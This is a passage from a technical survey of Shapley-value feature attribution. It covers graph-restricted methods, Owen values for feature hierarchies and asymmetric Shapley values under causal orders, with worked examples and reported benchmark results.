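Their algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, lists every set of nodes that fits inside some receptive field and runs the network once for each, with all other nodes masked. It can then calculate the dividends of these sets without running the network again, because every subset of a listed set is also on the list. All other dividends are zero, so these dividends describe the game completely and can be used to calculate exact Shapley values or interaction scores for pairs, triples or larger groups.

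The number of runs depends on the graph and on the number of layers. For graphs with 15 nodes, the counts, including one run with every node masked, are:

| Graph | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 56 | 192 | 640 |
| Ring | 61 | 241 | 961 |
| Star | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 |

The star saves nothing, because the hub's receptive field already contains every node after one layer.

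The sets on the list differ from the connected coalitions of the input graph. In a one-layer network on the path A–B–C, the embedding of B combines the features of A and C, so A and C can interact even when B is masked, although no edge joins them. On a longer path, four consecutive nodes form a connected coalition, but a one-layer network cannot produce a four-way interaction among them. For the Myerson value to be exact here, the graph would need an edge between any two nodes up to 2ℓ steps apart.

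For one real molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 runs instead of about a billion. On a set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, which have 30 atoms on average, they report needing roughly 100,000 times fewer runs with one layer, 10,000 times fewer with two and 100 times fewer with three. On a sparser set with 41 atoms on average, they needed a million times fewer runs even with three layers.

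Exact interactions also show joint effects that single-atom scores miss. In a network trained to detect benzene rings, the set of all six carbon atoms in the ring had the largest positive dividend in one molecule. In the 30-atom molecule, correctly classified as mutagenic, the bonds within the nitro groups (each with one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) contributed more than the nitrogen atoms alone.

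### Where the guarantee ends

The third step of the argument fails if the readout is not linear. Suppose the output layer squares the sum of two embeddings, h₁ and h₂. The result contains the term 2h₁h₂, which can create interactions between nodes at opposite ends of the graph. Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer network on the mutagenicity data, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network as the readout. The two versions were about equally accurate, and the scores for single atoms and pairs were similar in both, but the version with the neural network readout had interactions that extended beyond the receptive fields.

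Taking the maximum of the embeddings instead of their sum also breaks the guarantee. Explaining a probability breaks it too, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear. GraphSHAP-IQ therefore explains the score before that conversion.

A second limit is the number of model runs, which grows exponentially with the size of the largest receptive field. In a social network, a person with 40 friends has a receptive field of 41 people after one layer, which requires more than two trillion runs. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) timed GraphSHAP-IQ on several molecules. A molecule whose largest receptive field had 13 atoms took 17,037 runs and 13 seconds. One with a receptive field of 17 atoms took 286,782 runs and more than 15 minutes. Users can reduce the number of runs by setting a maximum interaction size, but the results are then approximate.

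The way absent nodes are represented also matters. If they are deleted along with their edges, instead of having their features masked, each remaining node receives information only from its own connected part. If the network also sums the node embeddings and has a linear output layer, its prediction is a constant plus a sum over the connected parts. This is Myerson's rule, so the Myerson value on the input graph equals the Shapley value. Averaging the embeddings breaks this equality, because the average divides by the total number of remaining nodes across all parts.

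So a restriction based on the same graph can be provable in one setting and only an assumption in another. One can verify the restriction by reading the model's code if it follows from the architecture and the treatment of absent nodes, but the model may violate it if it follows only from the input graph. This is probably a risk with brain networks, since their edges often record only correlated activity between regions.

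However, Muschalik and colleagues chose masking over deletion, partly because, as they note, networks trained on whole molecules perform poorly on isolated fragments.

### Dividing the credit along the input graph

Other methods use the input graph to change how credit is divided, and do not aim to reproduce the Shapley value. GStarX, which Zhang and colleagues defended with the "not a bad way" sentence, is based on the Hamiache–Navarro value. This value comes from a repeated adjustment of the game. In each round, every connected coalition S keeps its value and gains a small fraction τ of the surplus it could create with each neighbor j:

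v*(S) = v(S) + τ × Σ over neighbors j of [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) − v(j) ]

A disconnected coalition gets the sum of its connected parts' new values. If τ is small enough, repeating this update leads to a stable game, in which each single node's value is its attribution.

In the original loan example, with the path A–B–C, the Hamiache–Navarro value gives the features 16, 29 and 7, the same as the Shapley value. But if the three features also had a joint interaction, it would give half of that interaction to B and a quarter each to A and C, while the Shapley and Myerson values would give each feature a third. The Hamiache–Navarro value can therefore differ from the Shapley value even when the graph covers every interaction in the model, because it favors central nodes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the repeated sharing between neighbors resembles message passing, but this doesn't show that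 a particular network gives central nodes more influence.

Zhang and colleagues tested GStarX on six sets of graphs, made from molecules, sentences and synthetic shapes. Each method selected a small group of nodes. Removing a good selection lowers the predicted class's probability, while keeping only that selection preserves it. They combined the two effects into a single score, where a selection that makes no difference scores 0.5. GStarX averaged 0.573 and did best on four of the six sets. SubgraphX, an earlier method that searches for a connected subgraph with a high Shapley value, averaged 0.557. On one set of molecules, GStarX took 31 seconds per graph, compared with 76 for SubgraphX.

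*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extended the Myerson value to pairs of nodes. Its Myerson–Taylor index starts from Myerson's restricted game. The second-order version gives each node its individual dividend and splits the dividend of each larger coalition equally among all the pairs of nodes in it.

In the version of the loan example where savings and length of employment have an interaction of 6, the same index without a graph, known as the Shapley–Taylor index, gives 12 to the pair AB, 6 to BC and 6 to AC. On the path A–B–C, Myerson's game moves the interaction between A and C to all three features, and the index then gives each pair 2 of the 6 points, for totals of 14 for AB, 8 for BC and 2 for AC. Bui and colleagues prove that only this index satisfies five axioms, including versions of linearity and component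 efficiency. As with the Myerson value, the axioms do not show that the graph suits the model.

The explanation method MAGE calculates this index for every pair of nodes, then searches for connected groups whose nodes interact strongly with each other. These groups can support the prediction or count against it.

They compared MAGE with eight other methods on ten sets of graphs. In most of these the expected answer is known, because a planted shape or a particular chemical group determines the label. The sets of social media posts and film reviews have no expected answer, so for them Bui and colleagues measured the effect of the selected words on the model. Some of the results, along with one from Zhang and colleagues, show how much the ranking depends on the type of test:

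| Test | What it measures | SubgraphX | GStarX | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic molecules (Zhang and colleagues) | effect on the model | 0.525 | 0.617 | not tested |
| Twitter posts (Bui and colleagues) | effect on the model | 0.320 | 0.425 | 0.471 |
| Planted shapes (Bui and colleagues) | match with the expected answer | 0.620 | 0.180 | 0.858 |
| Mutagenic molecules (Bui and colleagues) | match with the expected answer | 0.595 | −0.018 | 1.000 |

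GStarX does well on tests that measure the effect on the model, but very badly on tests that measure the match with an expected answer. One of Zhang and colleagues' molecules suggests part of the reason. Chemists attribute its mutagenic effect to its nitro groups, but GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms, and this selection affected the network more than the complete groups did. If the network relies on the oxygen atoms, a test that expects the complete groups penalizes a correct explanation.

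Bui and colleagues also replaced their own index in MAGE with the Shapley–Taylor index and left everything else unchanged. The overlap with the planted shapes fell from 0.858 to 0.709 on one data set and from 0.832 to 0.636 on another. This is the best evidence that the restricted game itself helps. However, the planted shapes are always connected, which favors an index based on connected coalitions, and every method received the correct number of nodes in advance. The test shows that the index is good at finding connected shapes, but not that its scores describe the model more accurately than the Shapley–Taylor scores.

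MAGE also ignores the number of layers. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their index lets all nodes in a connected part interact, however far apart they are, although a network with few layers cannot combine distant nodes.

### Fitting a surrogate shaped like the graph

TN-SHAP-G uses the input graph more loosely, to approximate the game. The coalition values of a graph with n nodes form a table with 2ⁿ entries. A tensor network stores an approximation of such a table as small, linked arrays. Heidari and Rabusseau use one array per node and link the arrays of any two nodes that share an edge in the input graph. Each link has a size, χ, which limits how strongly the nodes on one side of the graph can affect the contribution of those on the other.

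When a single edge connects two halves of a molecule and the halves do not interact, a link of size 2 is enough, because the value of any coalition is the sum of the two halves' values. More complicated interactions between the halves need a larger link. Distant nodes can therefore interact, but the sizes of the links between them limit how complicated the interaction can be. Heidari and Rabusseau explicitly assume that the game's interactions are mostly local, or at least simple, when one cuts the graph in two.

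The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of coalitions.
2. Fit the arrays to the results by least squares.
3. Calculate the Shapley values of the fitted game exactly, without running the model again.

The last step includes each node independently with probability t. A node's Shapley value is the derivative of the expected output with respect to that node's own probability, averaged over t from 0 to 1. This derivative is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine the average.

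If the fitted game is within ε of the true value for every coalition, each attribution is within 2ε of the true Shapley value. In practice, one checks the fit on coalitions held out from fitting. This measures the typical error, so it can miss a few coalitions with large errors, but it does test the assumption for each graph.

On mutagenicity molecules with at most 20 atoms, the attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 to the exact Shapley values, where 1 means they are proportional. Heidari and Rabusseau needed about 50 model runs to pass 0.95, compared with 500 for sampling joining orders. For three-way interactions, similarity was only 0.48 until they added coalitions chosen to reveal interactions among triangles of atoms, which raised it to 0.91.

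For a single explanation of a small molecule, GraphSHAP-IQ is faster and exact. In one comparison it took 11.6 seconds, while TN-SHAP-G took 198, mostly to fit the arrays. After 50 queries about the same molecule, TN-SHAP-G was ahead on most molecules, but this comparison reran GraphSHAP-IQ for every query instead of storing its dividends. The advantage of TN-SHAP-G is clearer on large graphs. GraphSHAP-IQ ran out of memory on all four large protein graphs that Heidari and Rabusseau tried. TN-SHAP-G handled all four after merging their nodes into a few regions, although its attributions can't be checked against exact values, which nobody can compute at that size.

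They also tried a graph transformer, in which every node can draw on every other node in each layer, so the receptive-field argument rules out no interactions. On six mutagenicity molecules, the fitted game explained only 52% of the variation in held-out coalition values, compared with more than 90% for message-passing networks. The similarity to the exact Shapley values was 0.915, even after extra tuning. The molecules came from the same data set as before and had the same kinds of bonds, but the new architecture does much less to tie the model's interactions to those bonds.

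## What does a hierarchy of feature groups change?

A graph records which pairs of features are related. Grouping features is often easier than specifying these pairs. For example, savings and income describe an applicant's finances, neighboring pixels show the same object, and 24 hourly readings make up a day. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, uses such groups to divide credit among the features. Unlike the Myerson value, it leaves the value of every coalition unchanged and restricts only the orders in which features can join.

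### Arriving as a group

The Owen value is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the members of each group are added one directly after another. If savings (A) and income (B) form a group and length of employment (C) is on its own, four of the six orders remain: ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. In the other two, C comes between A and B.

As with the Shapley value, one can write the average as a weighted sum. Let feature i belong to a group of g features, and let there be m groups in total. R stands for a set of other groups, all of whose members are present, and T for a set of i's groupmates:

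Owen(i) = Σ over R, Σ over T of [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(R ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ T) ]

Here |R| is the number of groups, not features. The weights work as in the Shapley formula. The first accounts for the order of the groups, and the second for the order of the features within i's group.

In the original loan example, A adds 10, 22, 10 and 22 points in the four remaining orders, an average of 16. B averages 29 and C averages 7, so the attributions match the Shapley values. They match because the model has only pairwise interactions. In any pair of features, grouped or not, each comes first in half of the orders, so each still gets half of the pair's interaction.

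Grouping features can change how an interaction among three or more of them is divided. Suppose A, B and C share a three-way interaction of 12, which goes to whichever feature arrives last. Each feature is last in two of the six possible orders, so the Shapley value gives 4 to each. If A and B form a group, only the four orders that keep them together count. C is last in two of these, and A and B in one each, so the Owen value gives 3 to A, 3 to B and 6 to C.

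In general, the Owen value splits a dividend equally among the groups it involves, and then equally among its members within each group:

Owen(i) = Σ over all S that contain i of d(S) / (number of groups S involves × number of members of S in i's group)

The two values therefore treat an interaction the same way if all its features are in one group, or if it includes the same number of features from each group it involves.

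A, B and C have identical roles in the three-way interaction, so the symmetry axiom would require equal shares. The Owen value keeps the other three Shapley axioms but requires symmetry only among members of the same group and among groups. In return, the attributions of a group's members add up to the group's attribution, and the groups' attributions add up to the total. If A and B were a single player, they would get 6 of the 12 points, which is the sum of their Owen values, whereas their Shapley values add up to 8.

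### Groups within groups

In 1989 the economist Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to groups that contain smaller groups. The members of every group, at every level, must arrive together, and a dividend splits equally at each branching of the hierarchy. Suppose the interaction among four features, A, B, C and D, has a dividend of 24. If A and B form a group, that group and C form a larger one, and D stands alone, then D gets 12, C gets 6, and A and B get 3 each. If the features instead form two pairs, AB and CD, each feature gets 6, as under the Shapley value.

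A hierarchy also reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate, because a group outside the feature's own branch is either completely present or completely absent. For 16 features, the numbers of distinct coalitions, including the empty one, are:

| Hierarchy on 16 features | Coalitions needed |
|---|---|
| No groups | 65,536 |
| Two groups of eight | 1,020 |
| Four groups of four | 464 |
| Balanced tree that halves every group | 172 |
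| Chain that splits off one feature at a time | 65,536 |

For example, with four groups of four features, there are 16 ways to combine complete groups. Each group also has 14 subsets that are neither empty nor complete, and each of these can occur with any of the 8 combinations of the other three groups, which adds 4 × 14 × 8 = 448 coalitions. The chain does not reduce the number of coalitions, because every coalition is compatible with it.

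### The Partition explainer

The SHAP software library applies nested groups in its Partition explainer, which takes a tree that splits the features in two at each branching. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give the recursion behind it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Treat all the features as one region.
2. Split the region in two and evaluate each half, together with any features outside the region that are already present.
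3. Credit each half with the average of what it adds when it arrives before the other half and what it adds when it arrives after.
4. Choose the region with the largest attribution so far, split it in the same way, and repeat until the budget of model runs is used up.
5. Divide the credit of every unsplit region equally among its features.

In the loan example, suppose the tree first separates C from the pair AB. The pair adds 42 if it comes first and 48 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 45, and C gets 7. If the budget runs out here, A and B get 22.5 each. Evaluating A, B, AC and BC as well gives the correct values, 16 for A and 29 for B.

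Early stopping is unavoidable for images because each further level of a balanced tree roughly quadruples the number of evaluations. Scoring every pixel separately in a 256 by 256 image would take about 2.9 billion. With a limit of a few hundred or a thousand evaluations, most pixels share a score with their whole region. The tree then matters even when the model has no interactions, because it determines which regions get separate scores.

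### Trees that follow the image

For images, the Partition explainer normally halves a rectangle along its longer side, then repeats this on each half. Rashid and colleagues argue that these cuts don't take the image's content into account. An object rarely fills a rectangle, so it can take many cuts to separate it from the background. LIME, another explanation method, avoids this by first dividing the image into segments of similar appearance, but it cannot refine a segment that turns out to be wrong.

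ShapBPT replaces the grid with a tree built from the image. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest score. The score is the squared color range of the merged region times its area times the square root of its perimeter. The color term keeps areas of similar color together, and the area term keeps the tree balanced, because a chain-like tree takes a lot of computation to evaluate. In a test on 100 images, dropping the color term lowered the best overlap with the object's outline by 24%, while dropping the perimeter term lowered it by 4%.

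Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments, including image classification, object detection and finding defects in hazelnuts. They measured how the model's output changed as they revealed or hid the top-ranked pixels, and how well those pixels overlapped with an outline of the object. ShapBPT did better than the grid overall, although the grid did slightly better on one of the four scores for a standard classifier. The overlap scores are weaker evidence, because a tree that follows visible edges can score well on them even if the model relies on something else, such as the background.

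One experiment avoids this problem by replacing the model with a formula that returns the visible fraction of the object. This formula has no interactions, so both trees would give identical attributions if the calculation finished. ShapBPT scored better than the grid at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, so it gets closer to the same answer with fewer runs. This is a computational advantage, not evidence for a different division of credit.

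Twenty graduate students also ranked explanations of four images by helpfulness. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings and the grid in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the two other methods, LIME and GradCAM, was not significant at the 5% level. The students said they liked its crisp, clean pictures, but this preference doesn't show that the explanations were accurate.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, want the levels of the hierarchy to be consistent, so a model that recognizes a dog in a small region should also recognize one in the larger region that contains it. A rectangular grid can break this rule by joining the dog's face to a lot of background. They also criticize SLIC, a common method that groups pixels by color and position, because it can divide an object or merge unrelated things.

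O-Shap starts with image segments enclosed by detected edges. It runs the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the image masked, and merges neighboring segments that receive similar scores. The proof that this procedure satisfies the consistency rule relies on a merged region's score being roughly the average of its parts' scores, which may not hold if the model has strong interactions between the parts. Two segments with similar scores also might not interact at all.

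The results on a set of ImageNet photographs were mixed:

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP (fixed segments) | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Concentration on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with a bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

Zhou and colleagues compare O-Shap with the grid and SLIC versions only through example pictures, so the measurements don't show how much of the gain in overlap comes from the new segments.

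### Events and their features

Groups can also connect explanations at two levels of detail. A temporal graph records events between nodes, such as a user editing a Wikipedia page at a certain time, and a model might predict the next event. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) first gives each past event a Shapley value, then divides that value among the event's features, its time and the node it came from. Because each event is a group, the Owen values of its parts add up to the event's Shapley value, whereas Shapley values calculated directly for the parts generally would not.

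An exact calculation would need too many model runs, so they combine a random sample of sets of other events with a sample of sets of the event's own features. This still takes about 50 seconds per event, compared with 1.8 seconds for scoring all the events, so in their tests they divided only the three highest-scoring events.

The extra detail led Sussek and Heindorf to a bug. They trained a model to predict the time of an event in artificial data where every gap between events was 1. The model received only time differences, so it should have failed, but it was highly accurate. The event scores singled out one uninformative event, and the Owen values assigned most of its credit to the features of its source node, which were all zero. The cause was that when a node had no earlier neighbors, the software substituted dummy events dated 0, so the time since a dummy event gave the model the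 actual time.

### Choosing the groups

Grouping inputs by meaning makes an explanation easier to read. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) explains forecasts of electricity demand that use 2,184 hourly values. It merges these values into 13 players: one for each of seven days of past demand, and one for each of six other series, such as temperature and holidays. With a standard sampling method, this reduces the model runs per explanation from 4,368,000 to 26,000.

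Their own model also puts the seven days into one group, so that past demand counts as a single contributor alongside the other six. In an interaction among all 13 players, the Shapley value would give past demand 7/13 of the credit, while the Owen value gives it 1/7. The Owen value still requires evaluating all 8,192 coalitions, because only one group has more than one member. The grouping rests entirely on the judgment that past demand is one thing rather than seven. The attributes of an agent in a game can be grouped for similar reasons.

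Grouping by dependence has a stronger mathematical justification. Suppose two features are nearly identical readings of the same quantity, with an average of 0. The models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ make almost the same predictions. When both readings are 1, marginal filling-in gives the features attributions of 1 and 1 under the first model and 2 and 0 under the second, but their total is 2 in both cases. This matters to lenders, who regularly retrain their models and must, under US law, give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision.

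In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove that if the groups are independent of one another, marginal and conditional filling-in assign the same value to any given combination of complete groups. Both methods therefore give the same group totals, and two models with similar predictions on the data have similar group totals. For nested groups, the result holds at every level from the first independent one upward. It holds approximately when the groups are weakly dependent.

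This was also tested on two trained models with three features, two of which were near copies. The models' predictions differed by about 0.09 (root mean square). The marginal attributions of the near copies differed between the models by 0.18 and 0.19, because one model ignored the first copy and the other relied on it heavily. When the two copies formed a group, the group's attribution differed by 0.05.

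Adding up ordinary Shapley values within each group does not give the same guarantee. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a model multiplies features P and Q, which are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. A third feature is an exact copy of P, which the model ignores. When all three are 1, the attributions are:

| Method | P | Copy of P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, Shapley or Owen | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
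| Conditional, Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Conditional, Owen with P and its copy grouped | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Under conditional filling-in, adding a copy of P provides no new information but lowers the Shapley value from 1/2 for P alone to 1/3 for P and the copy combined. The Owen value restores the combined value to 1/2.

Miroshnikov and colleagues find such groups by clustering features with a measure that detects both linear and nonlinear relationships. In a test with seven variables, this recovered the three independent groups, while ordinary correlation missed most of the relationships. The stability result covers only the group totals, so retraining the model can still move credit between features within a group. The result is also of little use if all the features depend on one another, because the only independent group is then the complete set.

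A third option is to group features that interact in the model. If no interaction crosses a group boundary, the Owen value equals the Shapley value and one can analyze each group separately, as with the disconnected parts of a graph. The hierarchies above instead group features by color, similar scores, meaning or statistical dependence, which can conflict with the model's interactions. In the last example, P is statistically dependent on its copy but interacts with Q under marginal filling-in.

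The main objection to all these choices is that regrouping can shift credit between features even if the model and data stay the same. In the three-way interaction of 12, whichever feature stands alone gets 6, and the two that share a group get 3 each. A bank that wanted to make income look less important could therefore group it with savings. Deeper hierarchies allow much larger shifts. For an interaction among ten features, the Shapley value gives each a tenth, but a chain-like tree gives one feature half and two others 1/512 each.

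Analysts can guard against manipulation by fixing the groups before they see any attributions and by repeating the calculation with other reasonable groups. The scope for manipulation also depends on the model. If the model has no interactions among three or more features, every hierarchy gives the ordinary Shapley values, provided the calculation runs to completion.

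## What does a known causal order rule out?

A known causal order rules out any joining order in which an effect joins before its cause, whereas groups rule out orders that separate their members. The asymmetric Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over the remaining causal orders. Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed it in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, partly because analysts rarely have a full causal graph. Someone who knows only that age comes before education can use that fact without specifying how the other features are related.

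### Three orders out of six

In the loan example, savings earn interest, which counts as income, so an analyst might place savings (A) before income (B) and let length of employment (C) join at any point. This leaves three of the six orders.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| Average | 10 | 36 | 6 |

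The Shapley values were 16, 29 and 7. As before, each dividend goes to whichever of its features arrives last, so the asymmetric value is also a sum of shares of dividends:

ASV(i) = Σ over all S that contain i of d(S) × (fraction of allowed orders in which i is the last member of S to join)

Income is always added after savings, so it receives the whole 12-point interaction between them, which the Shapley value would split evenly. The 6-point interaction between income and length of employment is now split too, with 4 points going to income and 2 to length of employment. The analyst made no claim about the order of those two features, but requiring income to follow savings also makes it more likely to follow length of employment.

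The restriction also rules out coalitions. No allowed order produces a coalition with income but without savings, so the calculation doesn't use the values of B and BC. If 15 features form a single causal chain, only one order and 16 of the 32,768 coalitions remain. This makes it worthwhile to write the asymmetric value as a sum over coalitions, as van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) do in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. Their weight for feature i joining coalition S is the number of allowed orders of S, times the number of allowed orders of the features left after S and i, divided by the number of allowed orders of all the features. For income, coalition A has weight 1/3 and AC has weight 2/3, which again gives 32/3 + 76/3 = 36.

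Game theorists Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern defined this value in 1992, long before it was used in machine learning. They defined it for games under precedence constraints, in which some players cannot join until others have. *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints* (Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz, 2015) restates the axioms. Efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom stay, and a new axiom replaces symmetry. Under the new axiom, if only one coalition has a nonzero dividend, its members share that dividend in proportion to the number of allowed orders in which each comes last among them. In Faigle and Kern's games, a coalition that breaks the order is not assigned a value. A model does have an expected output when only income is known, but the asymmetric value does not use it.

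Algaba and colleagues also criticize counting the orders of all features together, because a feature that contributes nothing can then change how the others split an interaction. Suppose a model uses only A and C, which share an interaction of 6, so each gets 3. Now add a feature B that is an effect of A and contributes nothing in any allowed order. The three orders in the table apply again, and C follows A in two of them, so A gets 2 and C gets 4. Their alternative counts only the orders of the interacting features, which keeps the split at 3 and 3.

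### Causes first or causes last

Frye and colleagues object to the symmetry axiom because it requires features with identical information to share credit equally. They argue that if one such feature completely determines the other, an analyst might want to give all the credit to the cause. Any weighting of the joining orders satisfies the other three axioms, so the analyst can't use those axioms to decide which orders to keep.

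The distal approach puts causes before their effects, so it credits a cause with everything its value reveals about the output while its effects are still unknown. The proximate approach puts causes after their effects, so it credits a cause only with what it adds once those effects are known.

Suppose the earlier model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone adds 100 rentals for each extra degree. The temperature averages 15 degrees over the year and 25 in July, and on one July day it is 22. The prediction for that day is 700 rentals above the yearly average.

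| Filling-in and orders | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, any order | 0 | 700 |
| Conditional, all orders | 500 | 200 |
| Conditional, causes first | 1,000 | −300 |
| Conditional, causes last | 0 | 700 |

With causes first, season gets 1,000 because July is usually 10 degrees warmer than the yearly average, and temperature gets −300 because the day is cool for July. Marginal filling-in cannot produce this explanation because it gives season no credit in any order. Frye and colleagues therefore use conditional filling-in throughout, and van de Wiel and colleagues agree that accounting for direction should mean accounting for correlation too. Heskes and colleagues add that if causes come first and there are no hidden common causes, conditional filling-in gives the same coalition values as intervening on the features.

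Putting causes first suits a search for root causes. Van de Wiel and colleagues use this approach in medicine, where adding gene data to a clinical model often improves its predictions only slightly. This can make the genes look irrelevant even though they influence the state of the disease, because a model that already has the tumor stage may have much of their information. In data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer, they placed the genes before the tumor stage, a direction nobody is likely to dispute, and left age, gender and tumor site unordered.

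The case is less clear when the outcome causes the features, as when a model infers a disease from its symptoms. Suppose a disease raises the level of a protein, which in turn causes a rash. The protein comes before the rash in the causal order, so the rash gets no credit if it adds nothing once the protein level is known. But when a feature affects the outcome through a mediator, that first feature keeps its credit. *cc-Shapley* (2026) criticizes asymmetric values for this inconsistent treatment of mediation.

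### The original experiments

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was right for about 85% of the people in the test data, compared with about 76% for always guessing the more common answer. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education, marital status and occupation, but set no order within either group. This leaves 967,680 of the 479 million possible orders, and 271 of the 4,096 coalitions. They estimated the attributions from a million samples and averaged them over people, so each feature's average measures its contribution to the model's accuracy.

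With marginal filling-in, marital status received more credit than relationship, a feature that records a person's role in the household, such as husband. With conditional filling-in, the two received equal credit because they are closely correlated. Adding the causal order moved sex from a fairly small Shapley value to the largest asymmetric value, about 3% of the accuracy, because sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours.

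None of the four early features lost credit, which the paper attributes to placing them first. Placing a feature first doesn't guarantee this, since savings came first in the loan example and its credit fell from 16 to 10. Early features gain credit when the information they share with later ones outweighs any positive interactions.

The second experiment put a cause last to test for unfair discrimination. Frye and colleagues generated two sets of college applications, each with a gender, a test score and a choice of department. In both, 80% of women and 20% of men applied to the more competitive department. In the fair set, admission depended only on score and department, yet 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In the unfair set, a referral from someone at the college also raised an applicant's chances. Two thirds of men and one third of women had one, but the data did not record it. The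 admission rates were 64% and 36%, so they barely distinguish the two sets. (The admission formulas in the paper's appendix seem to have a sign reversed, since as printed they make the women's usual department the easier one.)

They trained a small network on each set and kept only the orders in which department precedes gender. Gender's average attribution was about zero for the fair set and clearly nonzero for the unfair one, where gender served as a proxy for the missing referrals. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were nonzero in both cases, so they could not distinguish the two. It also helps here that the later feature receives the whole interaction. If a model penalized women in only one department, an auditor would want that to count toward gender. However, the test assumes that department is a legitimate reason for rejecting someone. If the college had steered women toward the competitive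 department, the same order would hide it.

A third experiment used one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 readings, and a network that detects seizures. Because the readings are ordered in time, only one order is allowed. The asymmetric attributions fell roughly a hundredfold after the first 25 readings, while the ordinary ones varied less than tenfold over the whole second. But the ordinary ones used marginal filling-in, which may account for part of the difference. The running totals of the asymmetric values provide stronger evidence, because they closely matched the accuracy of separate models trained only on the readings up to each point. An analyst could use these totals to choose which features to drop without retraining the model each time.

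### Computing with fewer orders

Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove in *Beyond Shapley* that a known causal order can make an intractable calculation tractable for naive Bayes distributions. In these distributions, one root feature influences all the others, which are independent of one another once the root is known. Computing ordinary Shapley values with conditional filling-in is #P-hard for them, even when the model depends on a single feature. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would imply that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

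If the root is also the cause of the other features, the asymmetric values are much easier:

1. The root comes first in every allowed order, so its attribution is its value alone.
2. From then on the root is known, which makes the other features independent.
3. The other features can join in any order, so their attributions are ordinary Shapley values for a model with independent inputs.

The asymmetric values therefore take polynomial time for exactly those families of models whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time when features are independent. These families include decision trees but not neural networks in general. The causal graph must also match the graph of the distribution. Companeetz and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a simplification, because the arrows in a distribution's graph may represent statistical dependence rather than causation.

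For other graphs, allowed orders can be grouped together for a given feature if the same set of features precedes it in each, so the model needs to run only once for each distinct set. Suppose a root cause starts three separate chains of five features each. The 16 features have 756,756 allowed orders. But a feature in one chain always comes after the root and the earlier features in its own chain, and the first 0 to 5 features of each of the other two chains can also precede it, so there are only 6 × 6 = 36 possible sets.

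Companeetz and colleagues give an algorithm that finds these sets and counts the orders in each, for graphs in which every feature except the root has exactly one direct cause. Its running time is polynomial in the number of sets. On a simplified version of the standard test network Child, about 741 billion allowed orders reduced to about 2,003 sets per feature, and finding them took less than a second. The sets and counts do not depend on the model, so one can reuse them after retraining.

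The number of sets grows quickly with the number of branches. If the root has 15 direct effects and there are no other features, 16,384 sets can precede each effect, only half as many as with no causal order. This is the naive Bayes graph, the one case where the polynomial result applies, and grouping helps least there.

Grouping also helps when each coalition requires its own model. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) used ten groups of features to explain download speeds in a mobile phone network. Experts had arranged the groups in a causal graph, which allowed 1,134 orders. Adding the groups in these orders produced only 62 distinct coalitions, so training 62 models was enough.

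On larger graphs one can sample allowed orders, but giving each the same chance is not easy. A direct method chooses the first feature with probability proportional to the number of allowed orders that start with it, then repeats this for the remaining features. This requires counting allowed orders, which is intractable in general. Companeetz and colleagues provide a counting method for graphs that have no loops even when the directions of the arrows are ignored, and it works well if no feature has many neighbors. With 1,000 sampled orders on Child, the attributions were off by about 8% on average, and the largest relative errors were in attributions close to zero.

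### Adding weights to the order

A causal order alone gives every allowed ordering equal weight. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an analyst favor some of these orderings. Its main application is dividing credit among training examples, where an original must precede its copies and an analyst may trust some sources less than others. Each player i has a positive weight λ(i), and players with larger weights tend to join later.

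For a given order, look at the first t players to join. Some of them have no effect (in the causal sense) among the others, so any of these could have come last. Call them the candidates at step t. The probability of an allowed order is proportional to

Π over all t of [ λ(player at position t) × (number of candidates at t) / (sum of λ over the candidates at t) ]

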